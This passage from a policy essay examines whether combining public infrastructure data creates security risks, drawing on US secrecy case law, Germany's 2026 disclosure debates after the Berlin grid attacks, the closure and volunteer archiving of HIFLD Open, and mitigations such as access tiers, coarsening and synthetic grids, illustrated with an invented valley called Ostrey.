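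The Supreme Court quoted that passage in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about MKULTRA, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The Court let the agency withhold the names of universities and other institutions whose researchers had worked on the programme, because an observer might use those names to identify individual researchers. The link between an institution and its researchers is a data association, like the one between Ostrey's compressor and its power line. The Court relied on a statute that required the agency's director to protect intelligence sources, and no comparable statute covers the typical infrastructure map.

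All four cases concern facts that the government held and had not published. A privacy case is a closer parallel to a combined model made from public sources. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989), journalists asked the FBI for a man's "rap sheet", a summary of his arrests and convictions. Much of the information in a rap sheet is on public record in courthouses and police stations. The Supreme Court still let the FBI withhold the summary, reasoning that scattered records have a "practical obscurity" that a single computerised summary destroys.

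Supporters of restriction make almost the same claim about infrastructure, that the effort needed to assemble public information can protect it. The comparison is limited because the Court was weighing personal privacy, which doesn't apply to a substation, and deciding what a federal agency must release. It did not forbid anyone to visit the courthouses and compile the same summary.

### Pozen's criticism and the reply

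The theory became more prominent after September 11, 2001. The government refused to name hundreds of people it had detained during the investigation, arguing that a complete list would give terrorist groups a composite picture of how the inquiry was going. A divided appeals court accepted that argument in *Center for National Security Studies v. Department of Justice* (2003). Another appeals court had rejected a similar argument the year before in *Detroit Free Press v. Ashcroft*, where newspapers challenged the closing of deportation hearings. Its judges worried that the government could use the same reasoning to close any hearing.

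David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, examined this history in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). He thought the theory essentially valid, since adversaries do combine scraps of information, but he objected to how agencies and courts used it. An agency that invokes the theory predicts that an adversary might someday combine a harmless document with another piece of information and learn something damaging. The person requesting the document cannot refute this without knowing what the other piece is, and the agency may not know either. If the agency releases the document and nothing bad happens, it can still say that the adversary has not found the other piece yet. An agency could make this claim about almost any record, because almost any record could fit into some mosaic.

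Pozen argued that the theory also encourages judges to defer to agencies. A judge in an ordinary secrecy dispute can read the document and ask whether it seems dangerous, but in a mosaic dispute the document is supposed to look harmless, so the judge has little evidence beyond the agency's word. Pozen concluded that courts should examine mosaic claims more closely than precedent required.

Agencies can reasonably reply that they often cannot show the missing piece without disclosing it. If Ostrey's grid company had to explain publicly why it wanted to remove the third power line from its map, an honest explanation would reveal that the hospital depends on Mill and do more damage than the map.

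This is a good reason not to give the explanation in public, but it doesn't justify withholding it from everyone outside the agency. US judges can read documents and sworn statements in private, and a regulator could review a utility's explanation the same way. Infrastructure claims are also easier to test than intelligence claims, where the missing piece may be in a foreign government's files. A reviewer who has the three maps of Ostrey can overlay them and see whether the dependence on Mill follows. This would expose an unfounded claim, though it would not settle how much a capable attacker already knows.

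### Germany after the Berlin attack

Germany is now having this argument about infrastructure, and two attacks on Berlin's electricity network have made it urgent. In September 2025, arsonists attacked two high-voltage pylons and cut off about 50,000 customers for up to 35 hours. On January 3, 2026, an arson attack on a bridge carrying power cables blacked out nearly 50,000 households and more than 2,000 businesses. Power was not fully restored until the fifth day. These figures come from questions by Green members of parliament, printed with the government's answers in the Bundesregierung's *Stärkung der kritischen Energieinfrastruktur* (2026).

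According to the answers, the network met the *n−1 criterion* before both attacks. Under this usual planning standard, the loss of any one component should not interrupt supply. Each site had parallel lines, but the standard treats each cable as a separate component, and a fire can destroy several cables that run side by side.

The federal government also said that nobody had reported the bridge to it as a weak point beforehand. This suggests that the authorities themselves, at least at federal level, lacked a combined view of the network. Supporters of restriction can point to the damage done by targeting one well-chosen site.

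In the government's wider figures, police recorded 121 politically motivated offences against energy facilities in 2022, 173 in 2023, 151 in 2024 and a provisional 146 in 2025. Fifteen of the 591 cases were attempts. The government could not automatically identify the type of facility targeted in each case. The figures show that people regularly target energy facilities, but they don't show a steady rise or how offenders chose their targets.

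The gas pipeline operators were asking for change before the January attack. In FNB Gas' *Transparenz und Sicherheit im Gassektor* (November 2025), they objected that environmental transparency rules were making sensitive network data public. In a January 2026 paper, they named more sources of such data, including planning procedures, market transparency platforms and the federal infrastructure atlas. They asked parliament either to amend a pending law on critical infrastructure or to pass a resolution alongside it.

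On January 29 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, did pass a resolution with the law. heise online's *Security First*, a report on the leaked text, traced the proposal to a suspicion that the attackers could have used public site plans. The resolution's reasoning appears in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2022/2557 und zur Stärkung der Resilienz* (2026). Members accepted that each existing disclosure duty has a legitimate purpose, such as preventing builders from damaging buried lines. They argued that the threat had changed and that legislators must now consider how attackers could misuse the same information. Where the two conflict, they wanted security to take priority over other interests in information. They asked the government to:

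- review and adjust the disclosure duties of critical infrastructure operators;
- make sure that operators and authorities know and use the exemptions that already exist;
- review information that is already public and remove it where possible;
- press the German states to review their own rules; and
- seek fewer disclosure duties at European level.

The request about existing exemptions suggests that operators and officials have been publishing information the law already let them withhold. If so, part of the problem is how they apply the law, and better training might fix some of it without any new secrecy. The members wrote about information that reveals where critical infrastructure is and how it is designed, which an official could assess one map at a time. They did not discuss combinations of data.

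The law, dated March 11, did much less about disclosure than the resolution demanded. A Bundestag committee had added the requirement that the national resilience strategy consider transparency duties, but the law does not give security general priority over openness. The text in the Bundesgesetzblatt, the federal law gazette, does protect some documents even from the civil protection office. The office can demand documents if it suspects that an operator has failed to register a critical site. The operator may withhold some of them on security grounds, but must then supply the necessary information in another way.

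Some states moved faster. Berlin added ten grounds for refusing information requests, covering culture and finance as well as energy and transport, according to heise online's *Transparency Under Fire*. Baack (2026) reported in *Auch Brandenburg will Informationszugang einschränken* that by July the interior ministry in neighbouring Brandenburg was working on its own bill.

### The utilities' list

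BDEW, Germany's national association of energy and water companies, made the fullest German case, and the one that deals most directly with combining data, in a paper published on April 7. The paper covered eight sets of disclosure rules that BDEW wanted changed. BDEW argued that the places attacked in Berlin had been openly findable online and fairly easy to identify, and that AI changes the risk because it can automatically combine and analyse public information that was previously hard to find.

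Whether the claim about attackers' difficulties holds therefore depends on when it is made. Information that took a skilled person weeks to assemble from public websites in 2015 may have been reasonably safe there. If software can now assemble it in an afternoon, it is much less safe, even though nobody has published anything new. BDEW concludes that lawmakers should keep rebalancing transparency against security, but it offers no measurements of how much easier assembling the information has become.

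BDEW first criticizes the infrastructure atlas, a central collection of network data that the Federal Network Agency runs to help plan construction, especially of telecommunications lines. BDEW considers the current exemptions for critical infrastructure too weak and opposes plans to make companies deliver more data. It wants each operator to keep its own data and supply it directly to people who need it. It would require data only on infrastructure relevant to new construction.

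In Ostrey, no office would then hold an overlay. A thief or hacker would have to break into several systems to assemble one, and each operator would know who had asked for its data. But that separation is also why the hospital's dependence on Mill went unnoticed. BDEW's model can still produce the overlay if a planner has the authority to ask all three, knows that all three matter, and gets answers in compatible formats.

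Several other items on the list concern what data reveals in combination:

| Published information | BDEW's concern | What BDEW proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Maps of spare grid capacity | Fine detail would make targeted disruption easier | Show bottlenecks with less precision in place and time |
| The national energy data platform | Joined to locations, past power flows or market data, it could expose individual plants | Limit the depth of data, especially by plant and by time |
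| Drone flight restrictions | The shape of a zone and the reason for it can reveal a site's function and need for protection | Generalise or mask sensitive layers; give details only to authorised users |
| Tender documents | Descriptions of systems and their protection could help someone build up a full picture | Release sensitive parts late, or only to selected bidders |

Drone no-fly zones are the clearest example. Each zone protects a site, so a complete machine-readable file of the zones, with the reason for each, would be close to a list of the places the authorities consider important. BDEW accepts that pilots need to know the boundaries, but it wants to remove any information they don't need and to monitor and limit mass downloads.

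Security and usefulness are harder to reconcile in the capacity maps, because a map blurred enough to hide a critical substation may also hide the spare capacity that developers are looking for. The German draft rules would make local grid companies publish the available capacity at two levels of the network and update it every month. EU law requires an update at least every three months.

BDEW also worries that someone could use an information request to obtain content that a company had blacked out in a permit application. It therefore wants matching exemptions in the permitting laws, the freedom of information act and the environmental information act. This is sensible for a combined model, because one unprotected copy of the information is enough to complete the overlay.

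BDEW's most contentious request is for the law to make clear that a company's security justification, and the evidence for it, can themselves be secret. It also warns that demanding too much proof would make the protection useless. The American agencies gave the same reply, and Pozen's criticism applies here too. If the public can see neither the data nor the reason for withholding it, the decision can only be checked by an independent official who sees both and has the relevant expertise. BDEW does not propose a specific reviewer.

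Changing official disclosure duties would also not affect private maps. BDEW itself lists freely accessible infrastructure maps among the things that already make critical points easier to identify. The Bundestag's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026) covered private platforms separately in its study of disclosure rules, because limits on what private parties publish raise questions about fundamental rights and about which legislature has the power to act.

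### The Interior Ministry's draft

The federal Interior Ministry's draft of a "transparency adjustment law" became public on November 5, 2026. An earlier plan, in July, to narrow the freedom of information act had met strong opposition, including from Social Democrats in the governing coalition. Reuter (2026), in *Innenminister will Informationsfreiheit durch die Hintertür einschränken*, drew on an analysis by the transparency group FragDenStaat to report that the new draft would exempt information about energy, transport, finance, health, water, food, and information technology and telecommunications from the act. Those are seven of the ten sectors that the March law covers.

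This exemption is much broader than the one BDEW asked for in April. BDEW wanted an exception for security-relevant information about critical infrastructure, so someone would still have to decide whether a particular document is security-relevant. An exemption by sector removes that decision. It would cover a map of gas compressors and, on FragDenStaat's reading, could cover a ministry's correspondence about hospital funding.

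The four premises justify withholding information that would reveal a damaging fact when someone combines it with other data. They don't justify a blanket exclusion, because most of a ministry's files on energy or health would reveal no such fact. Mosaic reasoning still tends to lead people toward one. If any harmless document might be the missing piece, reviewing documents one at a time can never be entirely safe, so excluding them all looks like the cautious choice.

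Article 2 of the draft contains the change to the freedom of information act. In *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten* (Atug, 2026), AG KRITIS, an independent group of specialists in protecting critical infrastructure, rejects that article as security through secrecy. The group broadly supports Articles 4 to 7, asking only for more precise wording. In mid-November the text was still a ministry draft, which the cabinet would have to adopt before the government could send it to parliament.

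## The case for keeping infrastructure data open

AG KRITIS agrees with the Interior Ministry that critical infrastructure is vulnerable and deserves legislators' attention, but disputes the assumption that less transparency makes it safer. Transparency campaigners, journalists, emergency planners and librarians also argue for openness, though some of their arguments can hold even if others fail. For example, someone can think it futile to hide a substation and still want to hide what it supplies.

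### Assets in plain view

In a statement that Atug published on November 12, AG KRITIS spokesman Johannes Rundfeldt said a saboteur doesn't need to file an information request to find a substation. Substations, pylons and compressor stations are large and stay in place for decades. Withholding their coordinates inconveniences every honest user, while an attacker can still find them with a short drive. PHMSA used much the same reasoning when it left breakout tanks on the public pipeline map.

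The best reply is that looking at a substation doesn't show what depends on it. A visitor to Ostrey could photograph Mill, the compressor and the hospital in one afternoon and still not know that the backup plant's gas supply relies on Mill. This reply is weaker if the third line runs on pylons, because the visitor can then follow it to the compressor on foot, whereas only a record shows where an underground line ends.

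Visibility is therefore a good reason to publish locations but a weaker reason to publish connections. The argument is also strongest when applied to one place at a time. Nobody can visit every valley in a country to find the hospitals that share Ostrey's problem, but someone with a combined national model could find them all at once.

### Secrecy and repair

Atug argues that protection comes from basic security measures, redundancy, maintenance, emergency planning and practised crisis response, and that the proposed secrecy adds nothing. AG KRITIS takes this principle from information security, where specialists have for decades rejected secrecy as a basis for protection. They hold that a designer should assume an attacker knows how the system works, and rely only on secrets that are easy to replace after a leak, such as passwords. The location of a power line does not meet that standard,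 because the owner cannot move the line after its location leaks.

Secrecy may also weaken the pressure to make repairs. If only the pipeline company knows that Ostrey's hospital depends on Mill, it can go another year without paying for a second power supply for its compressor, and the people of Ostrey won't know to ask why.

With the invented figures for Ostrey, there is a 1.2 per cent chance each year that Mill's own failures or informed attackers will cause a $50 million blackout. A repair reduces the expected loss far more than secrecy does.

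| Measure | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.012 × $50 million = $600,000 |
| Perfect secrecy, which stops the attackers but not the floods | 0.01 × $50 million = $500,000 |
| A second power supply for the compressor, so that the backup plant fails only 2 per cent of the time | 0.012 × 0.02 × $50 million = $12,000 |

Supporters of restriction can answer that secrecy is available today, before the second supply is built. A new power line might take four years, whereas a software company that publishes a flaw can often send out the fix within weeks. Perfect secrecy would save $400,000 over those four years, and it would not prevent construction of the line in the meantime.

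That is a fair answer if secrecy doesn't slow the repair. After the four years, each further year without the second supply costs about $490,000 even if the secret holds, so a ten-month delay would wipe out the savings from secrecy. The strength of this argument for openness depends on how good the evidence is that owners put off repairs when nobody can see the need for them.

### Who notices neglect

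Rundfeldt added that the press, parliament and specialists do need information requests to find out whether a substation is in good repair. Timo Lange of the lobbying watchdog Lobbycontrol warned that the Interior Ministry's draft would make cronyism and mismanagement in public infrastructure harder to uncover (Reuter, 2026, *Dobrindts Pläne sind „Angriff auf die Pressefreiheit“*). When the government announced its earlier plan in July, journalists pointed to dealings by coalition politicians that had come to light only through the freedom of information act (Reuter, 2026, *Angriff auf Informationsfreiheit sorgt weiter für heftige Kritik*).

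Those dealings show that the act exposes misconduct by politicians, but not that it exposes rusting equipment. Danica Bensmail, who heads the journalists' union dju, told Reuter that reporters covering infrastructure already find records closed to them. If so, the public has already lost some of the scrutiny that critics of the draft want to protect.

The grid operator TenneT wants details of sensitive sites and their protection to go only to public authorities. On that view, official inspectors can look for neglect on everyone's behalf. The cable bridge in Berlin is a problem both for that view and for the case for openness. Federal oversight had missed it, and no warning from the public reached the federal government either, although the public had the same chance to raise the alarm if the attacked sites were as easy to find online as BDEW (2026) maintains.

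Checking on maintenance also requires different records from the ones that most worry the utilities. A resident of Ostrey could learn from inspection dates and spending figures that repairs to Mill's flood defences are years overdue, without seeing which lines leave the substation. An overdue repair does hint at a weakness, but a good deal about maintenance can still be published without releasing network diagrams.

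### Objections to the German draft

Critics of the November draft mostly argue that existing law already protects sensitive data. Arne Semsrott of FragDenStaat calls the security concerns a pretext, because authorities can already refuse to release such data. The group says there is no evidence that a request under the act has ever made sensitive government information public, and that the federal government recently had to admit this in court, Reuter reported. FragDenStaat's petition to preserve the act had more than 685,000 signatures by November 10, and the group has handed more than 680,000 of them to Social Democrat politicians outside the Bundestag.

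The petition shows that many people value access to government files, but it doesn't establish whether a map is dangerous. The admission in court is better evidence, and it weakens the case for removing whole sectors from the act, because the government could not point to a leak that the change would have prevented.

A tally of leaks is weaker evidence about aggregation risk, because it would not include a harmless record that an official released and someone then combined with other data to reveal something sensitive. Much of the information that worries BDEW also reaches the public without any request. Grid companies would still have to publish capacity maps even if parliament repealed the freedom of information act.

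The federal commissioner for data protection and freedom of information, Moritz Hennemann, opposed the government's plans in October, according to *Bundesdatenschutzbeauftragter stellt sich gegen IFG-Pläne* (2026). A senior official in his office later considered the exemption in the November draft too sweeping and "legally questionable", because it would entirely exclude large parts of what the act now covers. Netzwerk Recherche, an association of investigative journalists, considers the change unnecessary because the act already has an exception for internal and external security.

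Almaz Teffera of Human Rights Watch told Reuter that current law sufficiently protects information relevant to security. In her view, government action must be open in principle, and officials should withhold information only in clearly justified exceptional cases. That standard is stricter than the draft's and would rule out an exemption for the entire energy sector. It could still allow officials to protect a combined map if they can name the fact that the map reveals and the harm that could follow.

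AG KRITIS comes closest to drawing that line, because it rejects the change to the freedom of information act but supports several of the draft's other articles. Atug says that confidential infrastructure data already can't be obtained under the current act.

### A public map for emergencies

The remaining two arguments are that many people besides attackers need infrastructure data, and that nobody can take it back after publication. The best case for examining both is Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD), a US federal collection of map layers that each show one kind of feature, such as hospitals or transmission lines.

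The collection grew out of the confusion that followed the September 11 attacks. In early exercises, one agency's map could show a power plant a mile from its position on another's, according to Project Geospatial's *The Rise, Power, and Uncertain Future of America's Open Infrastructure Data*. Officials and contractors began to assemble one agreed set of maps, which they first sent out on DVDs. Esri, the mapping company that supplied the software, announced in *DHS HIFLD Open* that DHS had opened part of the collection to the public in 2016.

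From then on, anyone could download files from the HIFLD Open portal, while a second portal, HIFLD Secure, held commercially licensed layers and layers marked for official use only. Officials sometimes moved layers from Secure to Open. Government slides from fiscal 2020, hosted by the Federal Depository Library Program (FDLP), record that the national inventory of dams had been moved this way.

Emergency staff used the data heavily. During Hurricane Harvey, the US Department of Homeland Security set up a special site with layers on nursing homes, levees and gas pipelines, and used map books to support search and rescue, according to its *New Geospatial Data Resources for Harvey Response and Recovery*. After Hurricane Maria, responders compared satellite images with HIFLD's record of what stood there before the storm.

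*Navigating the HIFLD Transition*, a 2025 briefing from the NAPSG Foundation, a non-profit that supports mapping in the emergency services, includes accounts from two local users. New Orleans relied on layers for hospitals, dialysis centres, refineries and ports, and checked its own records against them. Oregon's emergency management department mainly used the communications and energy layers to study areas at risk. This is the same kind of analysis as the Ostrey exercise, but done by people whose job is to prevent a blackout or respond to one.

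Officials can use HIFLD Secure instead of the open portal, which weakens the examples of New Orleans and Oregon. Project Geospatial reports that Bill Dollins, a contractor who worked on the programme from its early days, called the open portal a "nice to have" for the core homeland security mission. HIFLD Secure is much less of a substitute for a university researcher or a solar developer, who may have no federal mission and no sponsor.

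### Why DHS closed the portal, and what it moved

In June 2025 DHS announced that it would shut HIFLD Open by the end of September. It later brought the date forward to August 26, according to NAPSG Foundation's *News & Notes* (2025). Updates stopped on June 26.

According to Project Geospatial, DHS said it closed the open collection because hosting public data for preparedness, resilience and research was no longer a priority for its mission. DHS did not claim in that explanation that the layers were dangerous or that anyone had misused them, so the closure is poor evidence that the government had come to see the collection as a security risk.

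The way DHS sorted the layers also supports the case for openness. NAPSG Foundation says that the department moved selected non-commercial layers to HIFLD Secure if no other site hosted them. These layers ranged from energy, water and communications to schools, public venues and borders. Most of the remaining layers stayed available from the agencies that had produced them, and DHS issued a spreadsheet of links to those sources, which it called a crosswalk. *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* (Ross, 2025) accordingly lists HIFLD Open under discontinued tools rather than terminated datasets.

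Sources disagree about how many layers the portal held:

| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FDLP | Over 300 | HIFLD Open in fiscal 2020, with over 100 more in Secure |
| Ross | About 300 | HIFLD Open |
| DHS, on the portal's own page | Over 400 | HIFLD Open |
| NAPSG Foundation | Over 500 | HIFLD Open |
| Donnelly | 415 | Layers that volunteers archived |

The portal's own figure comes from the US Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data*. The last figure comes from *Federal GIS Data Saved and Archived* by Donnelly, the head of mapping services at Brown University's library. It is the most dependable because the volunteers catalogued the files one by one. Growth over time explains part of the difference between the figures. Someone may have reached 500 by adding the Secure layers to the open ones, but that is a guess.

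The closure of HIFLD Open hurt people outside government most. Public Environmental Data Partners' *Beyond Preservation* says DHS abandoned non-profits, researchers and academics, while officials kept their access to HIFLD Secure, which requires a federal sponsor and an approved data use agreement. Outsiders could still get most layers by searching dozens of agency websites and reconciling the formats themselves. They would have lost the layers that existed only on HIFLD Open if nobody had kept a copy.

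Even Oregon's emergency managers saved copies of the layers that were about to disappear, including some that DHS was moving to Secure, so that their partners would at least have a snapshot of the state.

DHS had done roughly what a rule on collections is meant to do, though secrecy wasn't its stated aim. Most of the items stayed public, but the convenient collection was gone. Catherine Meadows objected to such rules because people can put the collection back together. Here they didn't have to, because they had copied it while the portal was still running.

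### How volunteers republished it

In the summer of 2025, two volunteers with the Data Rescue Project, which saves federal data at risk of disappearing, set out to download the whole portal. One wrote scripts to fetch the files while the other checked for gaps and built an inventory. In the autumn, about twenty people uploaded the files to DataLumos, a public archive for government data, and students at Brown University tracked down missing layers. They finished in December, according to the archive record, the US Department of Homeland Security's *HIFLD OPEN GIS Data Index and Crosswalk* (2025). The volunteers also preserved the crosswalk.

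According to Project Geospatial, a Reddit user also spent two days copying more than 300 layers to a public folder because it was "better safe than sorry". Another copy of most of the collection is on source.coop, a data-sharing site, in a format suited to cloud computing. In 2026 a coalition of environmental data groups and the firm Fulton Ring opened a portal where users can search, preview and download more than 400 of the archived layers. Public Environmental Data Partners' *HIFLD Next* describes plans to update the layers.

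Closing the portal therefore did not take the data out of circulation. Conditions were very favorable for the volunteers, though. The data was in the public domain, anyone could download it in common formats, and DHS gave two months' notice. There is also no sign that DHS tried to stop the copying. A government that removed files without warning, or threatened people who republished them, might limit access more effectively for a while. It still could not reach copies on private computers, so removing a popular dataset mainly affects people who did not save it. The Bundestag's request that officials remove already public information "where possible" faces the same difficulty.

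Supporters of restriction can accept all of this and still conclude that, if publication is permanent, officials should be more careful before they publish anything. The volunteers could rescue only what DHS had already released, and Public Environmental Data Partners themselves note that the more security-sensitive layers were on HIFLD Secure. The volunteers' success does not show how well that portal keeps its contents private. No one could have rescued the six pipeline attributes that PHMSA decided not to collect in 2019.

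Ageing also makes the snapshot less useful, which closing the portal could not do. Donnelly expects it to serve mapmakers for a couple of years and then become mainly a historical record. DHS had already let the hospitals layer go out of date while the portal was still open. Ross warns more generally that volunteers can revive a discontinued tool but need new federal data to keep it useful.

But old data loses its usefulness faster for some people than for others. Copies of Ostrey's three maps saved in 2025 would be of little use by 2028 to a solar developer looking for spare grid capacity, because other projects would have taken some of it. The same copies would still reveal that the hospital depends on Mill, until someone built the compressor a second supply. A list of this week's line repairs, however, would be useless to an attacker within a month. Ending publication can protect facts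 that change that quickly, even if every past release is still in circulation.

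## The case for graded access and reduced detail

The arguments for restriction and for openness mostly treat a map as something that people either have or don't have. A third position starts from what people want the map for. Most users need an answer or a rough picture, so a small group can keep the full combined model while everybody else gets less. In Ostrey the needs would differ roughly like this:

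| Person | Question | What would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Where does the grid have room? | Spare capacity by district, then one exact figure for the chosen site |
| Hospital manager | Can one event cut off both of my supplies? | Yes or no |
| Programmer testing a planning AI | Does it work on a realistic grid? | An invented grid |
| Engineer designing the compressor's second supply | Which substations are dry and have room? | The full overlay |

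Several methods can deliver these smaller answers, and each protects something different. Most fail when someone combines several answers, which is the original aggregation problem.

### Access tiers and records of use

The simplest method is to give different people different levels of detail. PHMSA's two pipeline viewers and HIFLD Secure work this way. BDEW wants the operator of Germany's drone map to classify each layer by its need for protection before publishing anything, and to limit downloads and log access.

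Logs and limits work best against bulk copying. Someone doing a siting study opens a few layers for one area, so an account that downloads a whole country overnight stands out. Logs and limits work badly against data association, which may take only two ordinary look-ups. Logging may still make people more careful with a file after they download it, if they know that the system records their names.

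Protection also weakens as more people get access. Suppose each authorised user has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of leaking the data or losing a password to somebody who will. With 20 users, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 0.2 per cent. With 8,000 users, roughly the number of officials who had access to PHMSA's restricted viewer in 2019, it is about 55 per cent. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, but any plausible figure gives a similar contrast.

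### The Chinese Wall

An ordinary tier grants access based on who a person is, regardless of what that person has already seen. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, a 1989 paper by Brewer and Nash, proposed a rule based on what the person has already seen instead. The rule comes from finance, where an analyst who knows one oil company's secrets must not advise its competitor.

They sort information into three levels. Single items belong to a company's dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a *conflict of interest class*. The computer keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, and marks every item that a user has opened. A user may open a new item only if it meets one of two conditions:

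- it belongs to a company dataset that the user has already opened; or
- it belongs to a conflict class in which the user has opened nothing.

A new user can therefore open any company's files first. After opening Oil Company A's files, the user can still open a bank's files but can no longer open Oil Company B's.

*Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls* (Sandhu, 1992) describes the purpose of a Chinese Wall policy as preventing conflicts of interest for individual consultants. Infrastructure needs different classes because the dangerous combinations usually involve data from different sectors, not from competitors. If Ostrey's detailed maps were confidential, the authorities could put the grid and pipeline maps in one class and the flood map in another. An analyst allowed one map from each class could then study floods alongside either network but could never overlay the two. A similar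 rule could also cover the consultant who collects several CEII documents from FERC in one year.

Two analysts can get around the Chinese Wall model by talking to each other. One opens the grid map, the other opens the pipeline map, and neither breaks the rule, because Brewer and Nash say the system counts only information the user has opened on the computer. They do block one indirect route, in which the first analyst copies grid data into a flood file that the second can read. Their rule for this is very strict. *On the Chinese Wall Model* (Kessler, 1992) replaces it with a version that adds walls as information moves between files, but this version can't stop analysts from sharing information in conversation either.

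Brewer and Nash also prove that a class with *n* datasets needs at least *n* users if every dataset is to be accessible to someone. For a bank, this sets a minimum number of staff, but it is also the number of people who have to pool their knowledge to reassemble the class. For Ostrey's two network maps, the number is two. The authorities could treat a whole firm as one user, which would prevent colleagues from pooling the maps, but not friends at different firms. They would also have to exempt the engineer who designs the compressor's second supply, because that job requires seeing both maps.

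For everyone else, Brewer and Nash allow a pool of "sanitized" information, disguised so that nobody can tell which company it came from. They assume that the disguise works and set aside inference, which is most of the problem for maps.

### Coarsening, and the second set of boundaries

Coarsening means lowering the precision of location, time or attributes before sharing data. A grid company might publish totals for a district instead of figures for a substation, or leave out what a site is for. A monthly average for a district would reveal far less than live power flows for each connection point every fifteen minutes, which BDEW particularly objects to sharing with anyone outside the industry.

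Suppose that Ostrey's companies had never published their detailed maps. The valley has six substations, which anybody can see from the road, but only the grid company knows the following:

| Substation | Spare capacity | Do several essential services depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey | 9 MW | No |
| Bell | 13 MW | No |
| Mill | 2 MW | Yes |
| Orchard | 18 MW | No |
| Quarry | 25 MW | No |
| Tannery | 17 MW | No |

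The company publishes only totals for two planning districts:

| Planning district | Spare capacity | Shared substations |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (Abbey, Bell, Mill) | 24 MW | 1 |
| Lower (Orchard, Quarry, Tannery) | 60 MW | 0 |

A water company wants to build a treatment works that needs 15 MW, away from any substation that other essential services already share. It can choose the lower district from this table alone, because the three substations there have 60 MW between them and at least one must have 20 MW or more. The water company then picks a field and asks the grid company for one exact figure. Someone trying to find the shared substation learns from the table only that it is one of three.

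A year later the county's emergency office publishes the same totals, but by fire district:

| Fire district | Spare capacity | Shared substations |
|---|---|---|
| North (Abbey, Bell) | 22 MW | 0 |
| South (Mill, Orchard, Quarry, Tannery) | 62 MW | 1 |

The first release narrowed the shared substation to Abbey, Bell or Mill. The second ruled out Abbey and Bell, leaving Mill. Subtracting 22 from 24 also gives Mill's exact spare capacity, 2 MW. Neither office published a figure for any single substation, and each release would have passed a careful review.

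Every publisher could use the same boundaries, but somebody would have to know about all the releases, and in Ostrey the grid company and the emergency office have no particular reason to talk to each other. A single publisher can make the same mistake over time. If one large customer connects to the grid between two monthly updates, the drop in the district's spare capacity is roughly that customer's demand.

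Engineers use a more technical form of coarsening, *Kron reduction*, which removes chosen points from a network model and replaces them with equivalent connections so that the remaining points behave exactly as before. Wu and Dvorkin (2026), in *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics*, show that a reader can sometimes reverse it. In their small example, four points connect only to a fifth in the middle. Removing the middle point leaves six equivalent lines among the other four. A reader who knows the original layout can use the six published line values to recover the four original ones exactly. When the reduced network has fewer lines than the original, many originals would fit, so the reader needs extra measurements.

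### Questions in, checked answers out

The owner can keep the exact map in a secure environment and let people send queries to it, instead of handing out a rough map. National statistics offices already let researchers study confidential records on similar terms. In Ostrey, a developer could send in a program that tests 500 fields against all three maps. A checker would read the result, and the developer would receive a ranked list of ten fields but not the maps.

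Having a program answer questions from exact data gives better answers than coarsening the data does, but it fails in much the same way. Suppose someone asks whether the hospital would lose power if Abbey, Bell and Mill all failed, and the answer is yes. They then ask about Abbey and Bell alone, and the answer is no. Together, the answers reveal that the hospital depends on Mill when the other two are down, yet a checker who looked at each answer separately might have approved both.

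Refusing the second question can still reveal sensitive information if the checker refuses only when the true answer would reveal it. It is safer to refuse whole types of question, such as any about what a named hospital depends on, without looking at the answers. But the hospital's own manager has a good reason to ask that, so a secure environment still needs access tiers. It also needs a record of every earlier question and, like the Chinese Wall, has no defence against users who compare their answers.

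### Leaving the data with its owners

Companies could go further than BDEW's plan for separate storage and exchange only the results of calculations, so the full overlay wouldn't have to exist anywhere. For example, the pipeline company could send the grid company the compressor's meter number. The grid company would look up which substation feeds that meter, compare it with the hospital's substation, and reply only whether the two are the same. With cryptographic methods known as *secure multi-party computation*, organisations can calculate a joint result without showing each other even the meter number.

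A result of "shared" still reveals the protected fact, though. These methods hide a calculation's inputs but not its output, so somebody still has to decide who receives the result.

A joint calculation also tests only the dependencies that its designers thought of, whereas a planner with the original three maps can notice one that nobody suspected. Mistakes are harder to catch as well. If the compressor's meter number is out of date, the calculation could return "not shared", and no one would have an overlay on which the error might show up.

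### Grids that do not exist

A programmer testing a planning AI doesn't need data about Ostrey or any other real valley. In 2016 researchers at the University of Illinois set out to create *synthetic grids*. *A Methodology for the Creation of Geographically Realistic Synthetic Power Flow Models* (Gegner, Birchfield and colleagues, 2016) describes these as entirely fictitious networks with the defining characteristics of the real US transmission system.

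Birchfield, Schweitzer and colleagues (2017), in *A Metric-Based Validation Process to Assess the Realism of Synthetic Power Grids*, start from public information about population and power generation and place invented substations to match it. Each substation has one or more *buses*, the points in a model where lines and equipment connect, and transformers join buses at different voltages. Their program then adds lines in repeated rounds, using a simplified calculation of power flows to choose among them. It limits the number of possible lines by drawing a mesh of triangles between neighbouring substations. About 75 per cent of real transmission lines follow an edge of such a mesh, so the program rarely has to consider lines between substations that are not neighbours.

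The harder job is to show that the result resembles a real grid. Birchfield and colleagues measured the restricted models of the eastern and western US grids, along with twelve smaller areas cut from them, and turned the measurements into tests. Some of them are simple proportions:

| Feature | Typical range |
|---|---|
| Generating capacity above peak demand | 20–60 per cent |
| Substations that contain generation | 5–25 per cent |
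| Generating units in operation | 60–80 per cent |
| Lines per substation, at a single voltage | 1.1–1.4 |

Both new grids passed the tests. The smaller has 200 buses and 111 substations across fourteen counties in central Illinois.

These ranges summarise thousands of substations, so publishing them reveals almost nothing about any single substation. For the same reason, a synthetic grid can't help with a real repair. For example, an invented substation near a real hospital doesn't show what supplies that hospital.

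Snodgrass, Greene and colleagues (2026), in *EPIGRIDS*, document seven open synthetic grids with between 250 and 78,484 buses. The program that built them looks for the set of lines that carries power from generators to customers over the least total distance. On the paper's reported measures, the new grids are less realistic than older synthetic grids. The new eastern and western grids are 9 and 16 per cent denser than the real ones, while the older synthetic grids for the same areas are within 6 per cent of the real density. The five largest new grids meet between 5 and 8 of 13 published realism criteria, and the two older ones meet 10 and 12.

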